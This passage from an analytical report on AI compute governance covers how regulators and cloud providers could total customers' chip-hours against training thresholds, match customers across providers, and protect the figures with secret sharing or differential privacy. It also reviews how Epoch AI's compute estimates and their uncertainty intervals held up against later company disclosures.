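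Published figures can be hard to reproduce for the same reason. Heim and colleagues write that a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the formula gives about 38,000. They don't state a peak rate in their footnote. At 989 trillion, 60,000 would be right if utilisation were about 22%.

A customer's total also includes compute used outside its final training run. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that total use could be two to four times the compute of the training run, because developers experiment and revise. A customer with a total of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have made a run of 0.8 to 1.5 × 10²⁵, which could be on either side of the threshold. The total can show that a customer had enough compute to cross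 a threshold, but not that its training run crossed it.

Egan and Heim suggest automatic warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a threshold. In the example, each provider's figure ends at 77%, so all four would get the 50% warning after about 59 days. If the providers' assumptions are right, two 50% warnings about the same customer mean that its total has reached the threshold. Providers could therefore detect this case by comparing warnings, without exchanging amounts. The comparison would miss a customer with many small contracts.

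Heim and colleagues also want providers to estimate how fast a customer can compute, because a customer may switch providers. If the customer had rented all 10,000 chips from one provider at a time, spending 22.5 days with each, each provider's total would again be 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But each would also know that it had supplied enough chips to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days.

### Recognising the same customer

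Before anyone can add up the records, they have to know which ones concern the same customer. Suppose the four providers and a reseller, R, hold these records:

| Record held by | Customer named in it | Million H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | 5.4 |
| B | A subsidiary of X with a different name | 5.4 |
| C | X | 5.4 |
| D | R | 5.4 |
| R | X | 5.4 |

Matching by name misses the subsidiary and gives X 16.2 million hours, while matching by parent company gives the correct total of 21.6 million. But if D has also traced its chips through R to X and lists them under X, the sum rises to 27 million, because R has already reported the same chips. One way to avoid this double counting is to collect hours only from the firm that deals with the final user, which works only if resellers have to report too.

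Egan and Heim propose that providers collect a unique number for each large customer, such as its tax number, and the names of its beneficial owners. Under US rules, beneficial owners are the people who exercise substantial control over a company or own at least 25% of it. Where relevant, providers would also look into anyone the customer sublets compute to.

Cloud providers could ask large customers for their Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial firms already use, instead of inventing their own code. The identifier works across borders, and its public register can also list a firm's parent company. Tax numbers are a poor way to match a multinational's records because they differ from country to country.

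Even with perfect identifiers, an analyst has to choose how to attribute some usage. If two companies each own half of a joint venture that uses 4 million chip-hours, the analyst could assign each owner either 2 million or the full 4 million. Assigning the full amount is more cautious for checking thresholds, but it would count the venture twice in a total for the whole market.

### Who would do the adding

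In the simplest arrangement, every provider reports its large customers to one regulator, which adds up the reports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes twice-yearly reports that would work much like this. Egan and Heim propose a narrower scheme, in which providers would check the identity of customers above a compute threshold and report only those that match a profile the government considers high-risk. Checks that start at the threshold would miss the customer in the example, so Egan and Heim also want providers to share information with each other.

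A shared platform could identify customers who use several providers without giving each provider a list of its rivals' customers. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a method for finding the entries that two lists have in common. In one version, each of two providers scrambles its customers' identifiers with a secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of the keys doesn't matter, so a customer on both lists gets the same code on both. The providers learn nothing useful from the other codes. This method identifies shared customers but doesn't add up their compute.

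Auditors could also add up one customer's hours across several providers by checking the providers' bills. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes audits of the capacity that cloud providers supply to customers, and rates them as new, moderately effective and relatively invasive. The United States does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

A provider could learn a lot about a rival's business from the number of hours the rival's customers rent. Egan and Heim acknowledge that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing this information. They point out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission accepted companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats, and ask for similar guidance on compute. The comparison is not close, because a list of customers and volumes is much more useful for setting prices than a warning about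 malicious software. Reporting to a regulator instead avoids most of this problem.

Privacy law is also an obstacle when the customer is abroad. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government instead of the US government. This might satisfy local law, but it could split a multinational's total among several governments, which would then have to share their figures.

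Egan and Heim cite an estimate that banks, which have to check their customers' identities, spent $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022 on complying with financial-crime rules. They expect checks on compute customers to cost far less because so few customers would be above the threshold. In 2023 they suggested setting it at the compute used to train models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.

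A fixed threshold covers more customers as compute gets cheaper. In the example, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which costs $8 million to $11 million at the $1.20 to $1.50 an hour that large customers paid in 2025. If 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, at most about 4,900 customers could have reached that threshold over 90 days. The true number was surely much lower, because the largest developers each use hundreds of times that amount. At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the maximum falls to about 490 customers, few enough to check by hand.

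Adding up every provider's bills still misses compute that a developer runs on its own chips. When Anthropic buys TPUs instead of renting them, for example, that compute may not appear in the cloud companies' rental records. Heim and colleagues add that when a firm is both provider and developer, no independent supplier can check its figures. They suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. A developer could instead declare its own total, including owned chips, and each provider could confirm the part it supplied.

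A customer could also split its use across providers to stay below a threshold, though Heim and colleagues argue that few providers have enough capacity for this to be practical at the largest scale.

### What the US rule on remote access requires

A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires operators to add up some of the compute they supply, but not to combine their figures with those of unconnected providers. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, says the rule is meant to stop firms from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a group of countries that includes China and Russia, as determined by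 the location of their headquarters.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's processing rate multiplied by the bit length of its operations. AI 2027's forecast also uses this unit. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750.

Aggregate TPP measures capacity, so an operator can calculate it from the number and models of its chips without assuming a utilisation rate. The limit is also much stricter than a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take almost 13 months to reach that threshold using 16-bit numbers.

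WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to access at one data centre or across "linked" data centres, meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs might count as linked. If two cloud providers rent chips to the same company at sites that aren't linked, each would compare only its own figure with the limit.

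The rule is also unclear about whether an operator must combine the access that separate restricted customers have at its sites, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If two of these customers rent 500 H100s each, each has access to 7.9 million units and together they have 15.8 million. The operator is over the limit only if their access is combined. Operators that already supply a "significant" volume to restricted customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

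An older requirement is based on a share of compute instead of an amount. WilmerHale notes that exporters also need a licence if a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with over 50% of its compute. A company with access to 400 of a site's 700 H100s would meet that test at 57%, although that is only 6.3 million units.

The rule does more to identify customers than to total their use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre checks whether restricted parties own or control its customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. The rule also covers a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a restricted company.

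One set of reports will let the agency add up purchases from different suppliers by the buyer's parent company. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients that belong to US-headquartered companies. Suppliers that use the exemption must report every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the ultimate parent companies, the quantity of chips and their TPP among the reports' contents. The reports cover only chips sold in these five countries, not chips rented.

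The legal basis for going further is uncertain. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. Congress has not passed a bill that would give BIS explicit power over such services.

### Publishing a sum without revealing its parts

Providers could calculate a joint total without showing their own figures to anyone, by a method called secret sharing. Suppose that A, B and C supplied a customer with 5, 8 and 4 million chip-hours. Each provider splits its figure into three pieces between 0 and 99. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the last two digits of the sum equal its figure. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others:

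| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure: 5 | 62 | 71 | 72 | 205 |
| B's figure: 8 | 35 | 90 | 83 | 208 |
| C's figure: 4 | 17 | 48 | 39 | 104 |
| Last two digits of the column's sum | 14 | 09 | 94 | |

Each provider then adds up the three pieces it holds and publishes the last two digits of the sum. The published numbers are 14, 9 and 94. They add up to 117, and the last two digits, 17, are the total in millions of chip-hours. The method works for any total below 100 million chip-hours, and keeping more digits extends it to larger totals.

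A piece on its own reveals nothing about the figure it came from. B receives 71 from A, but it was equally likely to receive any other number from 0 to 99, whatever A's real figure was. The total, however, can expose a provider's figure. If A and B share their figures, they can subtract 5 and 8 from 17 and find that C supplied 4. With only two providers, each could work out the other's figure immediately. More elaborate versions of the method can hide the total and show only whether it exceeds a threshold, which is often all a regulator needs. No version can verify that a provider entered a true figure, so audits of the bills would still be useful.

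Another way to protect the parts is to add random noise to the total before publishing it. In differential privacy, the standard form of this idea, the amount of noise depends on the largest contribution it has to hide and on a number, ε, that sets the strength of the protection. A common choice is Laplace noise with a scale of

largest contribution to hide ÷ ε.

About 95% of the time, the published total is within three times this scale of the true one. With ε at 1, the results are:

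| Total | What the noise hides | Usual error | Error as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million hours from 3 providers | Any provider's figure, up to 8 million | ±24 million | 141% |
| 17 million hours from 3 providers | One contract of 0.1 million | ±0.3 million | 2% |
| 5,000 million hours from 5,000 firms | Any firm's figure, up to 8 million | ±24 million | 0.5% |

Adding noise therefore works for statistics about thousands of firms, but noise large enough to hide each provider's whole contribution makes a total from three providers useless. For a single customer's total, it makes more sense to use secret sharing and give the exact result only to the regulator.

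Employers in Boston have used secret sharing to measure differences in pay between women and men. In 2017, 114 employers contributed data on about 167,000 employees to the Boston Women's Workforce Council. Software in each employer's web browser added random numbers to the employer's figures to hide them, then sent the hidden figures to one organisation and the encrypted random numbers to another. Neither organisation could read any one employer's data, but together they could calculate the totals.

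Adding up one customer's compute is harder, because the calculation also has to match the customer's records across providers. In a 2015 study in Estonia, researchers linked about ten million tax records to half a million education records, without seeing either set, to find out whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. Online advertisers have a similar problem when they want to know how many different people saw a campaign on several platforms. Origin, a British service set up by advertisers, combines encrypted data from companies such as Google and Meta and adds noise to the results.

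Cloud providers don't appear to have tried any of this on compute. The closest work Heim and colleagues describe uses a protected area of the chip, which could let a customer prove how much compute it used without revealing its code or data. They consider this less well explored than similar methods for auditing finished models.

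## How errors add up, and how past estimates fared

Most totals of AI compute and usage are sums of uncertain parts. The uncertainty of the total depends on whether the errors in those parts tend to go in the same direction.

### Independent errors and shared errors

Epoch AI's medians for the five leading developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If the five errors are independent, an overestimate for one developer will often offset an underestimate for another. The margins then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The lower limits are 492, 575, 348, 390 and 64 thousand H100e below their medians, so the lower margin of the sum is

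√(492² + 575² + 348² + 390² + 64²) ≈ 922 thousand.

The same calculation for the upper limits gives 1,351 thousand, and the 90% interval for the sum is roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million. If all five estimates are too high or too low together, their errors don't offset one another, so the lower limits add up to 4.3 million and the upper limits to 8.8 million.

The truth probably lies between these cases. If ρ is the correlation between any two errors and *h* stands for the individual margins,

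margin of the sum = √((1 − ρ) × Σ*h*² + ρ × (Σ*h*)²).

| Correlation between errors | 90% interval for the sum, million H100e |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2–7.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.8–8.0 |
| 1 | 4.3–8.8 |

These intervals are approximate because the formula suits symmetrical errors, and several of the five intervals extend further above the median than below it. This asymmetry also makes the median of the sum 1–2% higher than the sum of the medians.

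Epoch AI's documentation shows that the five estimates have several inputs in common:

| Shared input | Estimates that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Deployment lag | OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and, less directly, Anthropic |
| Nvidia's mix of chips | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Ratio of IT power to server power (1.14) | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Database of chip owners | DeepMind, Meta |
| OpenAI's statements about gigawatts | OpenAI, Anthropic |

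Epoch AI judged how much compute DeepMind needed partly by comparing it with OpenAI and Anthropic, so an overestimate for those two could have raised the figure for DeepMind. The SpaceXAI estimate depends least on the others because it comes mainly from chip counts at two sites.

An error in one input, such as the deployment lag, can change several estimates. A lag of two quarters, the long end of Epoch AI's range, lowers the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab, which cuts the sum from 6.1 to about 5.7 million H100e. OpenAI's fleet would also contain fewer of the newest chips, so its estimate for the same power would fall by about 0.3 million H100e. A similar adjustment to Anthropic's Nvidia and Google chips removes another 0.1 million, which leaves about 5.3 million.

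When two totals share an error, dividing one by the other can partly cancel it. With that long lag, the five developers' compute would be lower, but their share would rise from 38% to 44% because fewer chips would also be running worldwide.

### Parts of a fixed total

Errors offset each other when an analyst divides a known total among several owners. Suppose a chip designer sold exactly 100 units, and the analyst assigns 50 to company A, 30 to company B and 20 to everyone else. If A really has 45, the others together must have 5 more than estimated. An analyst who treated "A" and "everyone but A" as independent estimates, each with a margin of 5, would calculate a margin of about 7 for the total, even though the total is known exactly.

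But comparisons between the parts get worse. If the 5 missing units belong to B, the gap between A and B is 10 instead of 20. An error in the total does not change the owners' relative sizes. Epoch AI's figures for owners of Nvidia chips contain both kinds of error, because both the total and the shares are estimates.

A fixed total can also expose mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the owners database records that the researchers had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "Other" category. The error added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total. Correcting it in April 2026 brought the sum of the owners back into line with the sales database. A 90% interval would not have revealed this error, because the intervals cover uncertainty in the inputs but not mistakes in the arithmetic.

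### Several reports of one figure

Agreement between analysts is weak evidence if they all started from the same document. Suppose that a leaked figure has a typical error of 20%, and each analyst who uses it adds an independent error of 10%. The average of *n* analysts' estimates then has a typical error of

√(20² + 10² ÷ *n*) percent.

The error is 22.4% for one analyst's estimate and 20.6% for the average of four. With a hundred analysts, it would still be at least 20%. If the four estimates had been fully independent, the error of their average would have been 11.2%.

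The 1.4 GW that Epoch AI uses for Anthropic comes from one OpenAI memo, so it counts as one piece of evidence however many outlets repeat it. Repetition is less of a problem when the original source is good. Reuters and the Mint article *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* both report that Anthropic spent about $7.3 billion on compute in 2025. Both took the number from the company's prospectus, which is a single source but a strong one.

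### Estimates that later disclosures tested

A few companies have since published figures that can be compared with estimates or their inputs. In the table, a positive error means the estimate was too high.

| Quantity | Estimate | Disclosed value | Error | Was the disclosure independent of the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% | Yes |
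| Nvidia's Hopper chips, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% | No, it influenced the prices in the model |
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% | Partly |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2024 | 506,000 H100e, from spending | 384,000 H100e, converted from 0.6 GW | +32% | Partly |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.64 million H100e, from spending | 1.74 million H100e, converted from 1.9 GW | −6% | Partly |
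| Anthropic's compute spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | −7% | Unclear, the press report may rest on company figures |
| Server power of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 | 202 MW | 210 MW | −4% | Yes, but its meaning is uncertain |
| Power of Colossus 1 and 2, spring 2026 | 830 MW | 1,000 MW | −17% | No, the estimate used chip counts from the same filing |
| Buildings running at Abilene, April 2026 | 4 | 2 | +100% | Yes |

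The largest error in a chip count was for Amazon's Trainium2. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of these chips, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026, Amazon said that over 1.4 million had "landed". That could mean delivered or running, and Amazon gave the figure five weeks after the end of the year, but Epoch AI thinks these ambiguities add only about 10% to the uncertainty. Adding 10% to 1.4 million gives 1.54 million, which is still well below the range.

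The researchers started by counting 1.3 million chips at two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, including a million that Amazon had planned for the Indiana site by the end of the year. They assumed that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI later estimated that the two sites had about 1.03 million chips, or 74% of Amazon's total. The site count was therefore too high by a factor of 1.26 and the assumed share too low by a factor of 1.42, which multiply to give the whole error of 1.79.

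Better evidence was available from Morgan Stanley, which had used the capacity of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC to forecast that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be made in 2025. You and colleagues thought this looked too low because it conflicted with their count at the two sites. Epoch AI's revised timeline puts deliveries that year at 1.1 million chips.

Nvidia's chief executive disclosed sales of 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model overestimates the Hopper chips and underestimates the Blackwell chips, possibly because it assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. These errors nearly cancel in the total chip count, which is 6.84 million in the model, 2% below Nvidia's 7 million. They cancel less when the chips are measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), because a Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 times as much as a Hopper chip,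 so the model's total is 7% too low.

The agreement on Hopper does not independently test the model, because Epoch AI used Nvidia's disclosure to adjust its price assumptions. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales database reports a bug that had made prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Correcting it gave more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had disclosed, so the researchers raised their price assumptions, which left the total almost unchanged. That was a sensible use of the disclosure, but the Blackwell figure is a more informative test because Epoch AI did not adjust its assumptions to close that gap.

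OpenAI disclosed its power in gigawatts, so the table's values for that disclosure are estimates converted from gigawatts. The comparison tests whether reported spending and disclosed power imply similar fleets. The test is only partly independent, because the conversion depends on Epoch AI's judgement. Epoch AI took the gigawatts to mean IT power partly because the other reading gave a surprisingly low figure for the end of 2025.

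**Colossus.** SpaceX's filing for its share sale provides a check on estimates of power per chip. According to the filing, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the first cluster has about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power", or 1,909 watts per chip. Nvidia's specifications imply 4% less, or 1,833 watts, for a chip's share of its server. Epoch AI concluded that SpaceX meant server power. If SpaceX meant power for all IT equipment, Epoch AI's figure for that, 2,090 watts per chip, would be 9% too high.

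What counts toward a gigawatt matters more for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined. SpaceX put their total at about 1.0 GW in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI estimated 490 MW of IT power for Colossus 2 in early April, and its *Colossus 1* (2026) gives 340 MW for the other site, for a total of 830 MW. If SpaceX meant server power, the comparable estimate is about 730 MW, or 27% too low. If it meant the power of whole buildings, the estimate is 1.0 to 1.2 GW and could be exactly right. Some of the next chips may also have been running already.

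Satellite images had earlier been a much better guide to Colossus 2's power than Elon Musk's announcement. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI found only 350 MW of cooling at the site when Musk said it had reached 1 GW. That cooling limited what the site could run, and Epoch AI now thinks the site had 239 MW of IT power in January 2026. By June, cooling equipment implied about 850 MW of IT power, 10% less than the 946 MW implied by the chips listed in the filing. But Epoch AI used the cooling estimate to decide that those chips were running, so the two figures are not fully independent.

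**Anthropic's spending.** The prospectus showed that the reported figure of $6.8 billion was within the 20% margin Epoch AI had allowed. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, which leaves $5 billion for the second. If spending grew exponentially at a steady rate, these figures imply that it was running at $3.1 billion a year at the end of 2024, not the $3.6 billion Epoch AI had used. At Epoch AI's price per chip-hour, the lower rate would pay for about 182,000 H100e instead of 209,000. On this basis, the original estimate was about 15% too high, though the new figure is well inside its interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

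### Revisions without a disclosure

Researchers also revise estimates when they change their assumptions. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the compute in Google's TPUs by 36% after experts suggested that Google had switched to newer chips faster than it had assumed. The estimated number of chips rose by only 5% and their total cost by 3%. Almost all of the change came from assigning similar spending to more powerful chips.

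This revision is larger than the estimate's current interval, which extends 21% above the median. An interval covers uncertainty within a model's assumptions, and the experts had changed those assumptions.

The revisions for Google and Amazon partly cancelled, so the total changed less than either company's estimate. At the size of Google's fleet at the end of 2025, a 36% increase adds about 1 million H100e, while removing 1.1 million Trainium2 chips subtracts about 0.7 million. The net change is less than 2% of the world's 20 million H100e.

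### Whether the 90% intervals can be trusted

If 90% intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Testing this requires many intervals and independent disclosures, and only three cases here come close. The disclosed figure fell outside the range for Trainium2, but inside the ranges for Anthropic's spending and for how fast it grew during 2025. Both Anthropic figures come from the same prospectus, and the Trainium2 estimate was a "plausible range" with no stated probability.

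One miss in three is weak evidence about how reliable the intervals are. Three independent 90% intervals would produce exactly one miss 24% of the time. If the intervals contained the truth only 60% of the time, exactly one miss would occur 43% of the time, which is less than twice as often.

Twenty independent cases would allow a useful test of 90% intervals. There would be only a 4% chance of five or more misses if the intervals contained the actual value 90% of the time, but a 76% chance if they contained it just 70% of the time. Nobody has twenty such cases for AI compute, and the disclosures are a selected sample because companies choose what to publish.

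The intervals for the five developers have not been tested. Epoch AI's log for those estimates lists only their first release, in September 2026, and Anthropic's prospectus gives no power capacity to compare them with. Epoch AI's informal judgements have slightly better evidence behind them. It said it was most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Trainium, and its error was smallest for Nvidia and largest for Trainium.

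Some uncertainties are outside the intervals altogether:

- **Definitions.** The estimate for OpenAI excludes the Microsoft chips that serve its models. Including them at Epoch AI's high estimate would add about 0.4 million H100e, or 7% of the five developers' total.
- **Biased sources.** Epoch AI's wide range for Anthropic's power capacity is still centred close to OpenAI's number. If OpenAI understated Anthropic's capacity, a wider interval makes the truth less surprising but does not correct the median.
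- **Missing designers and owners.** Epoch AI thinks that chip designers outside its sales database account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. This omission can only make the total too low. The database now includes one more Chinese designer, Cambricon, whose chips from 2024 and 2025 add only about 35,000 H100e. Until April 2026, the owners database also left smuggled chips out of its estimate for China.

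Readers who need a cautious range should widen the published one, and widen it more for individual companies than for the world total.

### Levels and growth rates

An estimate can be badly wrong about the level and still right about growth. If every estimate is *b* times the true value, then

measured growth = (*b* × later value) ÷ (*b* × earlier value) = true growth.

When Epoch AI revised its Trainium2 estimates, the chip count for the end of 2025 fell by 44%, but the growth rate barely changed. The original figures were about 500,000 chips at the end of 2024 and 2.5 million a year later, a fivefold increase. The revised figures are about 300,000 and 1.4 million, a 4.7-fold increase. The similarity doesn't independently confirm the growth rate, because both versions took the split between years from the same SemiAnalysis chart.

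The bias has to stay constant. If an estimate covers a share *c*₁ of the total at first and *c*₂ later,

measured growth = true growth × *c*₂ ÷ *c*₁.

Epoch AI's register of data centres covered 26% of the world's AI compute on 31 March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, and 46% on 3 December, according to Epoch AI's latest estimate. Coverage therefore grew 1.77-fold. If the world's capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, it would have grown 1.9-fold in those eight months, but the compute in the register would have grown 3.4-fold. Someone who converted the register's growth to an annual rate would report sixfold growth instead of 2.6-fold. China's token counts probably also contain a jump caused by wider coverage.

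An error that changes over time distorts estimated annual growth less when the data span more years. If an estimate is 10% too low at the start and 10% too high at the end, it overstates total growth by a factor of 1.22. Over one year, that turns 2.6-fold growth into 3.2-fold, but over five years it adds only about 4% to the annual growth factor.

Forecasts are more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to errors in the estimate of current compute. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year, even an overestimate as large as the one for Trainium2 would make the forecast date for reaching a given amount of compute only about seven months too early. That error is the same however distant the date is, whereas the error from a wrong growth rate increases with every year of the forecast.

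The two estimates of OpenAI's compute nearly agree for the end of 2025 but imply 4.5-fold and 3.2-fold growth during that year. Extending the faster rate for two more years gives about 36 million H100e, while the slower rate gives about 17 million.

Forecasts of when OpenAI and Anthropic might use half of the world's AI compute depend on both their starting share and how fast it grows. If their combined share starts at 20% and rises by a third each year, they reach half in 3.2 years. Starting at 15% delays this by one year. If the share starts at 20% but rises by only a sixth each year, it takes 5.9 years.
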